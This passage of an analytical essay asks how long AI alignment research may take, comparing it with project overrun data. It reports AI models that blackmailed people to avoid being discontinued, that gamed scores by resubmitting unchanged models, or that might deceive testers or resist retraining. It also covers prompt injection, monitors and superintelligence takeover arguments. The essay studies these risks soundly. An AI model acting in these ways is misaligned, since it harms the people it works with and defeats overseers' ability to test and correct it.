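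Marshall and Meckling partly avoided this problem by including some cancelled weapons at their last available estimate. This is better than leaving them out, but estimates tended to rise as development continued, so the last one was probably still too low. Medical researchers have a more reliable method for patients who are still alive when a study ends. They record that each survived for at least a certain time, and fit the distribution to these minimums together with the exact survival times of patients who died. Analysts could now record ITER the same way, as having taken at least 20 years since the 2006 treaty.

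How a programme is recorded also depends on when the dataset is compiled. The campaign to achieve ignition missed its deadline in September 2012, and Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012) reported that the government would not extend it. A dataset compiled the following year would have listed the campaign as a failure or left it out, while one compiled ten years later would have listed the effort as a success with a very large overrun. *NASA Acknowledges James Webb Telescope Costs Will Delay Other Science Missions* reported that a House subcommittee proposed cancelling the telescope in 2011. If it had been cancelled, a dataset of launched missions would lack one of its worst overruns.

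These corrections assume that every programme would succeed eventually. An open question may have no answer of the kind the researchers want, or none they can reach. If there is any chance of that, the average time to success is infinite, however thin the tail is for the programmes that do succeed. The median is still usable if more than half succeed, but it is later than the record of successful programmes suggests. If 60% of textbooks are finished, a group that wants even odds of finishing on time has to allow as long as it took for five-sixths of the finished books to be completed, because five-sixths of 60% is half of all the books.

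## What is the case for treating alignment research as repeatable work?

Sequencing the human genome was a repeated operation and finished early, while fusion ignition took far longer than planned because nobody knew whether it could be achieved. If alignment research is mostly like sequencing, its overruns should have a fairly thin tail, and some researchers think it has become much more like sequencing.

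Companies develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, in two stages. They first train a model to predict huge amounts of human text, then adjust its behaviour in post-training. They repeat this process for every new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, so its researchers had two chances in six months to correct problems they had found in the previous model. Jan Leike, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that safeguards can therefore improve in small steps along with the models.

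Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, goes further and argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that developers are already basically succeeding at making AI systems do what people intend. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* gives two of his reasons. He thinks training on human text gives a model a fairly good grasp of human values before post-training begins. He also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because he expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

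### One cycle of alignment work

If alignment research is repeatable, each repetition consists of finding a failure and fixing it. The best-documented example concerns agentic misalignment, in which an autonomous model harms people to protect itself or its goals.

1. **Find the failure.** By early 2025, companies were making heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Leike recalls that most of the resulting models would blackmail people to prevent their own discontinuation.
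2. **Build a test.** Researchers wrote scenarios, or "honeypots", that tempt a model to do harm, and counted how often it did.
3. **Try mitigations.** Leike's colleagues made example answers for the model to imitate, new prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model that scores its answers.
4. **Measure.** In Sonnet 4.5, the rate of agentic misalignment fell to almost zero.
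5. **Reuse the method.** The rate was still almost zero in the models Anthropic had released by January 2026, when Leike wrote.

Anthropic later found a better fix, which was to train a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This worked as well as training on honeypots and was 28 times as efficient, needing only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words). The conversations look nothing like the test, in which the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act, so the model could not simply have learned to recognise the test scenarios. That is an advantage because Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, still behaved worse in situations far from its training data.

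Leike also reports progress on automated auditing, a broader measure in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in the model under test and another judges the result. Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still. A model might score well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, after which the model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. However, he calls the audit very imperfect, and Anthropic was measuring its own models.

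The cycle has several features from the checklist. The same team and methods carry over from one model to the next, and each round is short. If a mitigation fails, the team loses an experiment rather than the whole model.

### Automating the cycle

AI systems can now run much of this cycle themselves. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. A larger test followed in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures:

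| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says, under pressure, something it knows to be false |
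| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could build on it. Agents could not train the small model on answers from Claude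 or any other stronger model.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, although its ordinary average is 63%. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks scores zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

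According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The models the agents trained did better than the originals on almost every failure in conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool. But when agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

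Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might raise its score. None of the 39 became a reported method.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

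The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not treat it as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. They add that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. The score on the benchmark that the agents never saw doesn't have this bias, because that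 benchmark played no part in choosing the top method.

Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it is. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans only 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average over six human proposals. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

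The comparison is stronger evidence for the value of repeated attempts than for AI agents being better researchers. People with relevant experience but no chance to experiment did worse than agents that could try 150 methods. Starting from a human idea also did not help the agents, in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. For these failures, progress seems to depend more on trial and error than on a rare insight, as we would expect of repeatable work.

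The agents were also cheap to run. Each costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours each cost $960, not counting the processors for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, cost $1,200.

### Do fixes carry over to the next model?

The IT data suggest that repeating a procedure thins the tail only if something useful carries over from one project to the next. For alignment research, that would mainly be the fixes and the tests.

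The evidence on fixes is mixed. The agents' methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones used to develop them, but these larger models had at most a few tens of billions of parameters. In a second experiment, closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a slightly more capable model to train, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

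This is impressive for so little data, but the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it is a weaker test than an unseen benchmark. The early version had also already received some training on alignment-relevant data.

An earlier attempt to carry a method over to a commercial model failed. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They scored methods on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

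Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found the right way to draw out the model's own judgments, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models used to develop them. Builders face a similar problem when a design that suited one site doesn't suit the next.

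Fixes can also interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to behave consistently can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. If each fix creates m new failures on average, then by the earlier formula for spreading faults, each original failure requires 1/(1−m) fixes in total. Ten failures would need about 13 fixes if m is 0.2, but 100 if m is 0.9. Nobody has measured m for alignment, but agents reduced all ten failures together in separate week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. This suggests that m is not close to 1 for these failures.

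### Failures that researchers cannot yet measure

All of these results depend on having a test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they gave a revised version of the study a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or very rare, so the agents have nothing to optimise.

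Other failures might take too long to test. The agents could try about 150 methods per failure because each method needed only half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on a task for two days, five agents each running one test at a time would need 60 days to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to improve more slowly on such failures, possibly more slowly than AI capabilities do.

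Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, for which no one has a clear test of success, such as judging whether the evidence shows that a model is safe. Automated researchers could make systematic errors in these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next model.

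Running more agents might not help much. A commenter on Leike's post argues that human science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If the correlation between the agents' errors is 0.5, the earlier formula for averaging over correlated units implies that averaging the judgments of a thousand agents reduces the error no more than averaging those of two independent researchers.

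Leike accepts that the problem is real, and reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. But he argues that researchers have already made several parts of the field measurable. They can score weak-to-strong training as Wen and colleagues did, use automated auditing to score the alignment of commercial models, and score methods for containing a misaligned model by having other AI systems attack those methods. He also thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Its supervisors could still check its work, and it could then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

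Researchers can also extend measurement by creating a failure on purpose. They train a "model organism", a model with a known fault, and check whether their methods can detect or remove it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, recommends this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) for failures that do not yet occur in practice. Because researchers built the fault themselves, they know whether a fix has worked. They still have to assume that a natural fault would respond the same way.

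Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the general case for learning from weaker systems in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people must align a sufficiently powerful AI on the first critical try. Christiano agrees but argues that researchers can learn useful things beforehand by studying small-scale versions of alignment failures, trying to meet standards for understanding what happens inside a model, and working on open theoretical questions. He also expected AI systems to help with research before they became catastrophically dangerous, and the automated studies of 2026 are an early sign of that.

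Christiano's optimism is limited, though. Companies can build profitable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He also notes that researchers in other fields often choose problems because they look solvable, whereas alignment researchers chose theirs because it is important. The success of ordinary research is therefore weak evidence that alignment research will succeed.

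### Chris Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, and the levels in between are, in order, the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a computer science question that has been open since 1971. People who disagree about alignment can mark how likely they think each level is.

The levels are so far apart that uncertainty about which one alignment belongs to could matter more than the risk of a large overrun in any single cycle. A researcher might accurately predict how long one failure will take to fix and still have no idea whether the whole problem needs twenty such fixes or something that no number of fixes would provide.

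Hubinger expects developers to succeed if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour they can easily detect, which would make it a trivial or steam-engine problem. The cycle for agentic misalignment fits that description. But he does not think the findings so far rule out an Apollo-scale problem, because researchers have mostly faced easy cases. People can still read and judge what current models do, and models that misbehave often explain why in their written reasoning.

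His estimate has moved towards the easy end because models have become much larger without text-only training making them catastrophically misaligned. At the start of 2024, he saw a 5–10% chance that such training would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, though he had never considered it the main danger. His reasoning implies that two further findings would move his estimate further: that misaligned behaviour remains easy to detect as models become more capable, and that training them on long real-world tasks does not give them hidden goals.

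In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, Transformer reports. The new estimate assumes that alignment research makes no further progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that much would start to break down once models far exceeded human ability.

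Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, disagrees with Hubinger even about the easy end of the scale. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but it had serious faults, and other inventors had to make the design practical. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle only in 1769, after four years of work. He had not fitted brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any serious mistake will be fatal. Experience with pumps would help, but the builder would not learn from it that the vehicle needs brakes.

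The analogy is weaker if the scale measures only the total amount of work, because a problem could take as much effort as the steam engine without requiring the same kind of accidents. But it does show that the case for repeatable work depends on whether developers can correct their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso and Dickens both expect developers to make mistakes with new models. Garriga-Alonso thinks they will be able to correct those mistakes in the next model, while Dickens thinks a mistake with a superintelligent model could leave nobody able to build another.

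## What is the case for treating alignment research as a one-off project?

People who see alignment as a one-off project are thinking of aligning the first superintelligence, a system better than people at almost every mental task. They don't deny that researchers can fix failures in current models one after another, but they see that as a different project. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so forecasters have no finished projects to use as a reference class.

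Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Steven Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the passage they consider central, which separates a "before" from an "after". In the "before" period, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, so developers can test an idea on it and survive if the idea fails. In the "after" period, the system would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so the same ideas have to work the first time.

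According to Adler, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could solve alignment by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, if they survived their failed attempts. Their argument therefore depends more on how many attempts people get than on how hard the problem is.

### Many repetitions within a single attempt

Developers do get many attempts at parts of the problem. Yudkowsky responds to this point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than expected, and France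 fell. France could have survived losing some of the war's many battles, but it could not go back and extend the line.

Workers installed the sixth of the ITER reactor's nine similar sectors almost half a year early, yet the reactor as a whole is nine years late. A solar farm is also a single project, but it usually keeps to its budget because it consists almost entirely of repeated parts. The repeated cycles of alignment work should likewise protect the whole project from overruns only if they make up most of what aligning a superintelligence requires.

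Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, describes a series of risky steps instead of one jump. In his view, each new level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work on weaker systems can lower that chance substantially. The steps end when a catastrophe happens or when people hand over to AI systems that can manage the risk from then on.

A made-up example shows how much learning between generations of AI could reduce the total risk. If each of ten generations carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is 65%. If researchers learn enough from each generation to halve the chance in the next, the total stays below 19%, however many generations follow. On Yudkowsky's view, the risk stays low while AI systems are weak and jumps when one becomes strong enough to win against humans. Halving the small early risk would do little to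 reduce the later one.

### When trial and error gives no signal

Researchers can learn from earlier systems only if they can see the failures. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth writes that engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks people will probably survive if this process works for AI, so researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail.

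Two of these failures are widely known. Capabilities could jump so suddenly that the first system to make the jump has to be right already, or a model could behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more robust.

One argument is that training hides problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, and customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, has the same effect. In one real case, a neural network learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that a human observer thought the hand was grasping it.

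More repetition may not help with hidden problems. Suppose each round of training fixes a share f of the faults that testers can see and merely hides a share h. After many rounds, the share of the original faults that ends up hidden is

h/(f + h)

If each round of training fixes 45% of the visible faults (f) and hides 5% (h), then after ten rounds almost none of 100 initially visible faults can still be seen, but about ten are hidden rather than fixed. Testers would see much the same result if training had hidden nothing. To leave fewer hidden faults, developers need a method that hides fewer faults for each one it fixes.

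Testers can also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works, and nobody thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. People could ask an AI system which questions matter, but they might be unable to check the answer. A medieval lord, for example, wouldn't know enough to judge between an adviser who says a strange powder will explode and one who says the ceremony that produced it lets people see distant places.

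Some harms appear too slowly for testing to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people's intelligence and aggression became apparent only after decades of widespread use.

Wentworth's last case, with an example from Christiano, is a goal that nobody can measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which work, but a friend who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice has no such test. Engineers in most fields know roughly what they want, whereas Wentworth thinks that working out what people want is a central part of alignment.

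A commenter objects that Wentworth treats the loop as either working or failing, when it could work to any degree, and techniques such as human feedback might improve it enough to matter. Wentworth replies that companies will use those techniques anyway, because customers complain about visible faults. That is a good reason for safety researchers to work on something else, but it doesn't show that the loop will fail. Wentworth puts the chance of failure close to 1 for AI with general human-level ability. The commenter points out that Christiano, whose argument Wentworth relies on, is far less pessimistic.

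In the work on agentic misalignment, test awareness seemed to explain little of the improvement, which shows that the loop can work despite some of these dangers. But researchers already knew how to provoke that failure and count how often it occurred.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Soares adds an argument about time. He thinks that some alignment research has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on understanding that the previous one produced. He illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years:

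- People can do 900 person-years in separate pieces of five years each.
- The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces, each of which takes 25 years however many people are available.

Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and the other 36 completing five short pieces each. Four thousand people would also need 25 years. If human-level general AI were 26 years away, research that brought it forward by two years would be fatal, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the short pieces.

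The long pieces are also more exposed to delays. If each of four pieces has an independent 20% chance of a serious delay, there is a 59% chance that at least one will be delayed, and the project has to wait for the slowest. Averaging over many units protects a total budget, but not a finishing date that depends on the last piece.

Soares doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without spending years rethinking the subject. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation to replace its flawed concepts, and if alignment needed this to happen three times, 25 years would be quick. By contrast, many people can study how current models behave at the same time.

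These examples show that some important research has been sequential, but they can't show how much of alignment research is sequential. Soares chose the figures in his model for illustration and says the real situation is more complicated.

Better tools might also make research less sequential. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing up the work and combining the results. One example it gives of such technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computing power at once.

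AI systems that think faster than people do could shorten even the sequential steps, if people can trust the results. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system able to solve alignment on its own would already be too capable and dangerous to trust. Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that it is hard to rule out AI systems capable enough to offer useful insights and still safe enough to use.

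### Space probes, reactors and computer security

The book compares alignment with three fields in which careful engineers still fail. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. In a nuclear reactor, a reaction can feed on itself faster than operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. In computer security, designers face an intelligent opponent who looks for unusual cases they missed. Kraus notes that a superintelligence could itself be that opponent.

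One of two Mars examples in Yudkowsky's 2026 essay is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers designed to accept software updates by radio so they could correct faults from Earth. In November 1982, after six years of operation, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not correct the mistake. A misaligned AI system that resisted retraining would create a similar problem, but deliberately.

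The other example is Mars Observer. The most likely explanation for its loss is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the eleven-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

Two of the three fields, aerospace and nuclear power, also have many large overruns in the Oxford data. But a project can stay within budget and still fail, as when a probe launches and then stops transmitting, so the data neither confirm nor refute the book's comparison.

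One reply is that all three fields learned from failures they survived. Adler notes that after a failed landing, a space agency can try again for hundreds of millions of dollars and a few years' work. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, in the book's online supplement, agrees that engineers can learn from a reactor explosion elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is harder than these examples suggest, because nobody would be left to learn from its failure.

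The supplement also concedes that alignment could be easier in one way. Engineers can't choose the physics of a reactor, but developers could choose a great deal about how their AI systems think if they fully understood those systems, which nobody is close to doing.

Kraus finds the analogies less decisive. The supplement lists reasons superintelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, such as its ability to copy and improve itself. He answers that nuclear weapons evolved from lethal explosives, while the AI systems that precede superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. AI developers therefore have plenty of small failures to learn from, as the other fields did.

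In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often moves from claiming that people get one critical try to claiming that they can learn nothing beforehand. The 2026 essay rejects the second claim. It says that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the lessons of earlier probes, and that NASA had learned a lot but not enough. Both sides now accept that some lessons carry over but disagree about how many.

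### Do methods carry over to stronger models?

Yudkowsky argues that a safe test differs from the real situation because it is safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because an intelligent thief would wait for the larger sum. Similarly, a weak AI system that reasons well would know that it could not defeat humanity, so its good behaviour might show only that it had nothing to gain by behaving badly.

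Other conditions would change too. If a superintelligence differed from earlier systems in ten relevant ways, and the alignment methods had a 90% chance of still working after each change, they would still work after all ten only about 35% of the time. This assumes that the differences are independent and appear together. If they appear one at a time, developers may notice what has stopped working and fix it before the next one.

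Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AI systems that people can study safely and ones that could kill everyone. Perhaps they expect machine intelligence to advance sharply past some threshold, as human intelligence advanced beyond that of chimpanzees. He considers that far from certain. Without such a break, developers could keep carrying methods forward in small steps.

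Evidence from existing models is limited and mixed. The automated researchers' fixes carried over to somewhat larger models, but the idea Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did not, even though people could easily supervise the systems involved.

One failed attempt provides little evidence about superintelligence, but it suggests that a high score in a small experiment is not enough to show that a method is ready for a much more capable model.

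A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay sees reason for hope whether a failure appears early or late. Researchers can study a failure that appears early, and if it appears late, earlier AI systems can do a lot of useful work before then. This argument is weakest for a failure that exists early but stays hidden, the kind that worries Wentworth most.

### A deadline that others set

Alignment researchers, like Olympic hosts, work to a deadline that others set. Their deadline is when someone builds an AI system powerful enough to need their work. Olympic hosts know their deadline seven years ahead, but nobody knows when someone will build such a system.

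An Olympic host can hire more workers to finish a stadium on time. If Soares is right about sequential work, alignment researchers can't make up lost time by hiring more people. A developer that also can't postpone the release has to accept weaker assurance, which might mean running fewer tests or relying on a less convincing argument that the system is safe. Someone compiling a dataset of overruns would still record the project as finished on time.

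Suppose the time alignment needs, divided by the planned time, has a Pareto tail starting at 1, and the deadline arrives at twice the planned time.

| Tail exponent | Chance that the work is unfinished at the deadline | Average further time needed if unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | 12.5% | 1 × the planned time |
| α = 1.5 | 35% | 4 × the planned time |

Under a fixed deadline, a fat tail therefore makes a shortfall in assurance both more likely and larger on average.

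The comparison with the Olympics has limits. Even the Olympic date moved when the pandemic postponed the Tokyo Games, a delay that Flyvbjerg and colleagues say added billions of dollars to the cost. AI developers have more freedom because no host contract sets a model's release date. They can delay the model, limit what it is allowed to do or stop training it.

Competition makes it harder to use that freedom. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, thinks it can be reasonable for a company to continue while its rivals do, but wants companies to say that they would stop if the others did. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to halt research leading to superintelligence. Kraus suggests that visible disruption from AI could alarm the public enough to make governments act. Without some agreement of this kind, a company that waits delays its own model but not the arrival of superintelligence.

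### The case for placing alignment with software

Alignment may resemble IT projects more than genome sequencing or a Mars mission. Several explanations that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed for the fat tail in IT project overruns also apply to alignment.

If Wentworth is right, working out what people want from an AI system is part of the research, so a sponsor can't write a complete specification at the start.

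Managers can't see progress on alignment the way they can watch a bridge being built. Kraus notes that a model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers, and that nobody can tell from looking at them what the model will do. Managers can judge progress only through tests that may miss something.

AI is an immature field. Adler contrasts it with nuclear engineering, where scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction grows out of control. Nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI, and developers rely on what the book calls "folk theories".

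In IT, connections between components seem to explain the extreme overruns better than these features do, and a trained model has many such connections. The same parameters produce all of its behaviour, and no standard interface separates one behaviour from another, so training that corrects one fault can affect others.

If alignment follows the IT pattern, researchers should complete many tasks on schedule and occasionally meet one that takes many times longer than planned. That one task could delay the project by years, even if most of the others finished early. If alignment required twenty tasks, each with the 18% chance of an extreme overrun seen in IT, and the overruns were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be about 2%.

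The quick fixes described in the last section are compatible with this placement. If each task had an 18% chance of an extreme overrun, ten in a row would still avoid one about 14% of the time. Researchers also chose failures they could measure, which are probably the easier ones to fix, so a run of successes is weaker evidence about the remaining work than it might seem.

This placement of alignment research is still an argument by analogy. The 18% figure comes from the costs of whole IT projects, and delays in IT seem to have a thinner tail than costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend modular design and slower decisions for IT projects, but developers racing towards the same capability may find it hard to slow down.

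### Which features does alignment research have?

The table applies the earlier checklist to alignment research and adds one item, the chance to try again. It separates repairing known failures from aligning a first superintelligence because the answers often differ. All the entries are judgments about structure.

| Feature that could thin the tail | Repairing known failures in current models | Aligning the first superintelligence |
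|---|---|---|
| Many similar units | Present: researchers repeat the same cycle for each failure | Absent: nobody has completed one |
| Short time from start to finish | Present: many experiments take hours or days | Disputed: Soares expects long sequential steps |
| Faults stay where they start | Disputed: one network produces all behaviour, but agents reduced ten failures together | Disputed: nobody knows how a fault would spread |
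| The same team and methods carry over | Disputed: the team does, but some methods have not worked on commercial models | Disputed: this is the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics |
| Freedom to stop, delay or reduce the project | Present: a developer can hold back a model | Disputed: one company's delay does not stop its rivals |
| Standard parts in place of bespoke ones | Present: researchers reuse benchmarks and auditing tools | Disputed: existing tools may not work on a much more capable system |
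| Small size | Present: one fix needs few people and little money | Disputed: estimates of the total work differ enormously |
| Usable before it is complete | Present: each fix improves the current model | Disputed: partial alignment might still allow a catastrophe |
| Clear goals | Present where a good benchmark exists | Absent: people have not agreed on what they want |
| Visible progress | Disputed: training may hide faults as well as fix them | Disputed: safe tests may not resemble real use |
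| A mature field | Absent | Absent |
| A chance to try again after failure | Present | Disputed: Yudkowsky and Soares expect none after a severe failure |

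## How should the comparison change a prior about how long alignment will take?

A prior is what a forecaster believes before seeing new evidence, usually written as probabilities. A forecaster might start with a 50% chance that alignment takes less than ten years and a 90% chance that it takes less than twenty. The record of overruns only shows how far estimates miss, so it can't supply those numbers. To use it, the forecaster needs an estimate to correct and a definition of done that somebody can check. Alignment lacks the agreed estimate and definition of done that a bridge project has before construction begins.

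### OpenAI's four-year goal

The best candidate for a baseline dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. According to a footnote, success would require evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved.

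Leike divided the four years into stages in an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at this research as a person. By mid-2026 the team should have mostly finished that system, which would then help them work out, by mid-2027, how to align a superintelligence.

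This provides a date, milestones and a test that outsiders apply, which is more than many research programmes have. But four years was a target rather than a forecast. Leike explained that the team wanted a goal that was ambitious, felt achievable, and would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. Because the date was chosen partly for when the answer would be needed, it may greatly underestimate how long the work takes. An overrun measured from it would partly reflect how ambitious the target was, as with SpaceX's deadlines.

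The test of whether alignment has succeeded is also weakest when it matters most. Leike told Filan that he feared a case in which a system is probably aligned, a few experts are still worried, and the company loses a huge amount of money every week it waits. People could then reasonably disagree about whether the work was done.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into its planned 48, after both leaders had resigned. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One added that nobody had specified whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but it told Axios that its research teams were taking over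 the work (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

A dataset of overruns would list Superalignment, if at all, as cancelled at about a fifth of its planned duration. Its overrun can't be calculated, and the case is weak evidence of how hard alignment is, because the team ended amid resignations and a dispute over resources.

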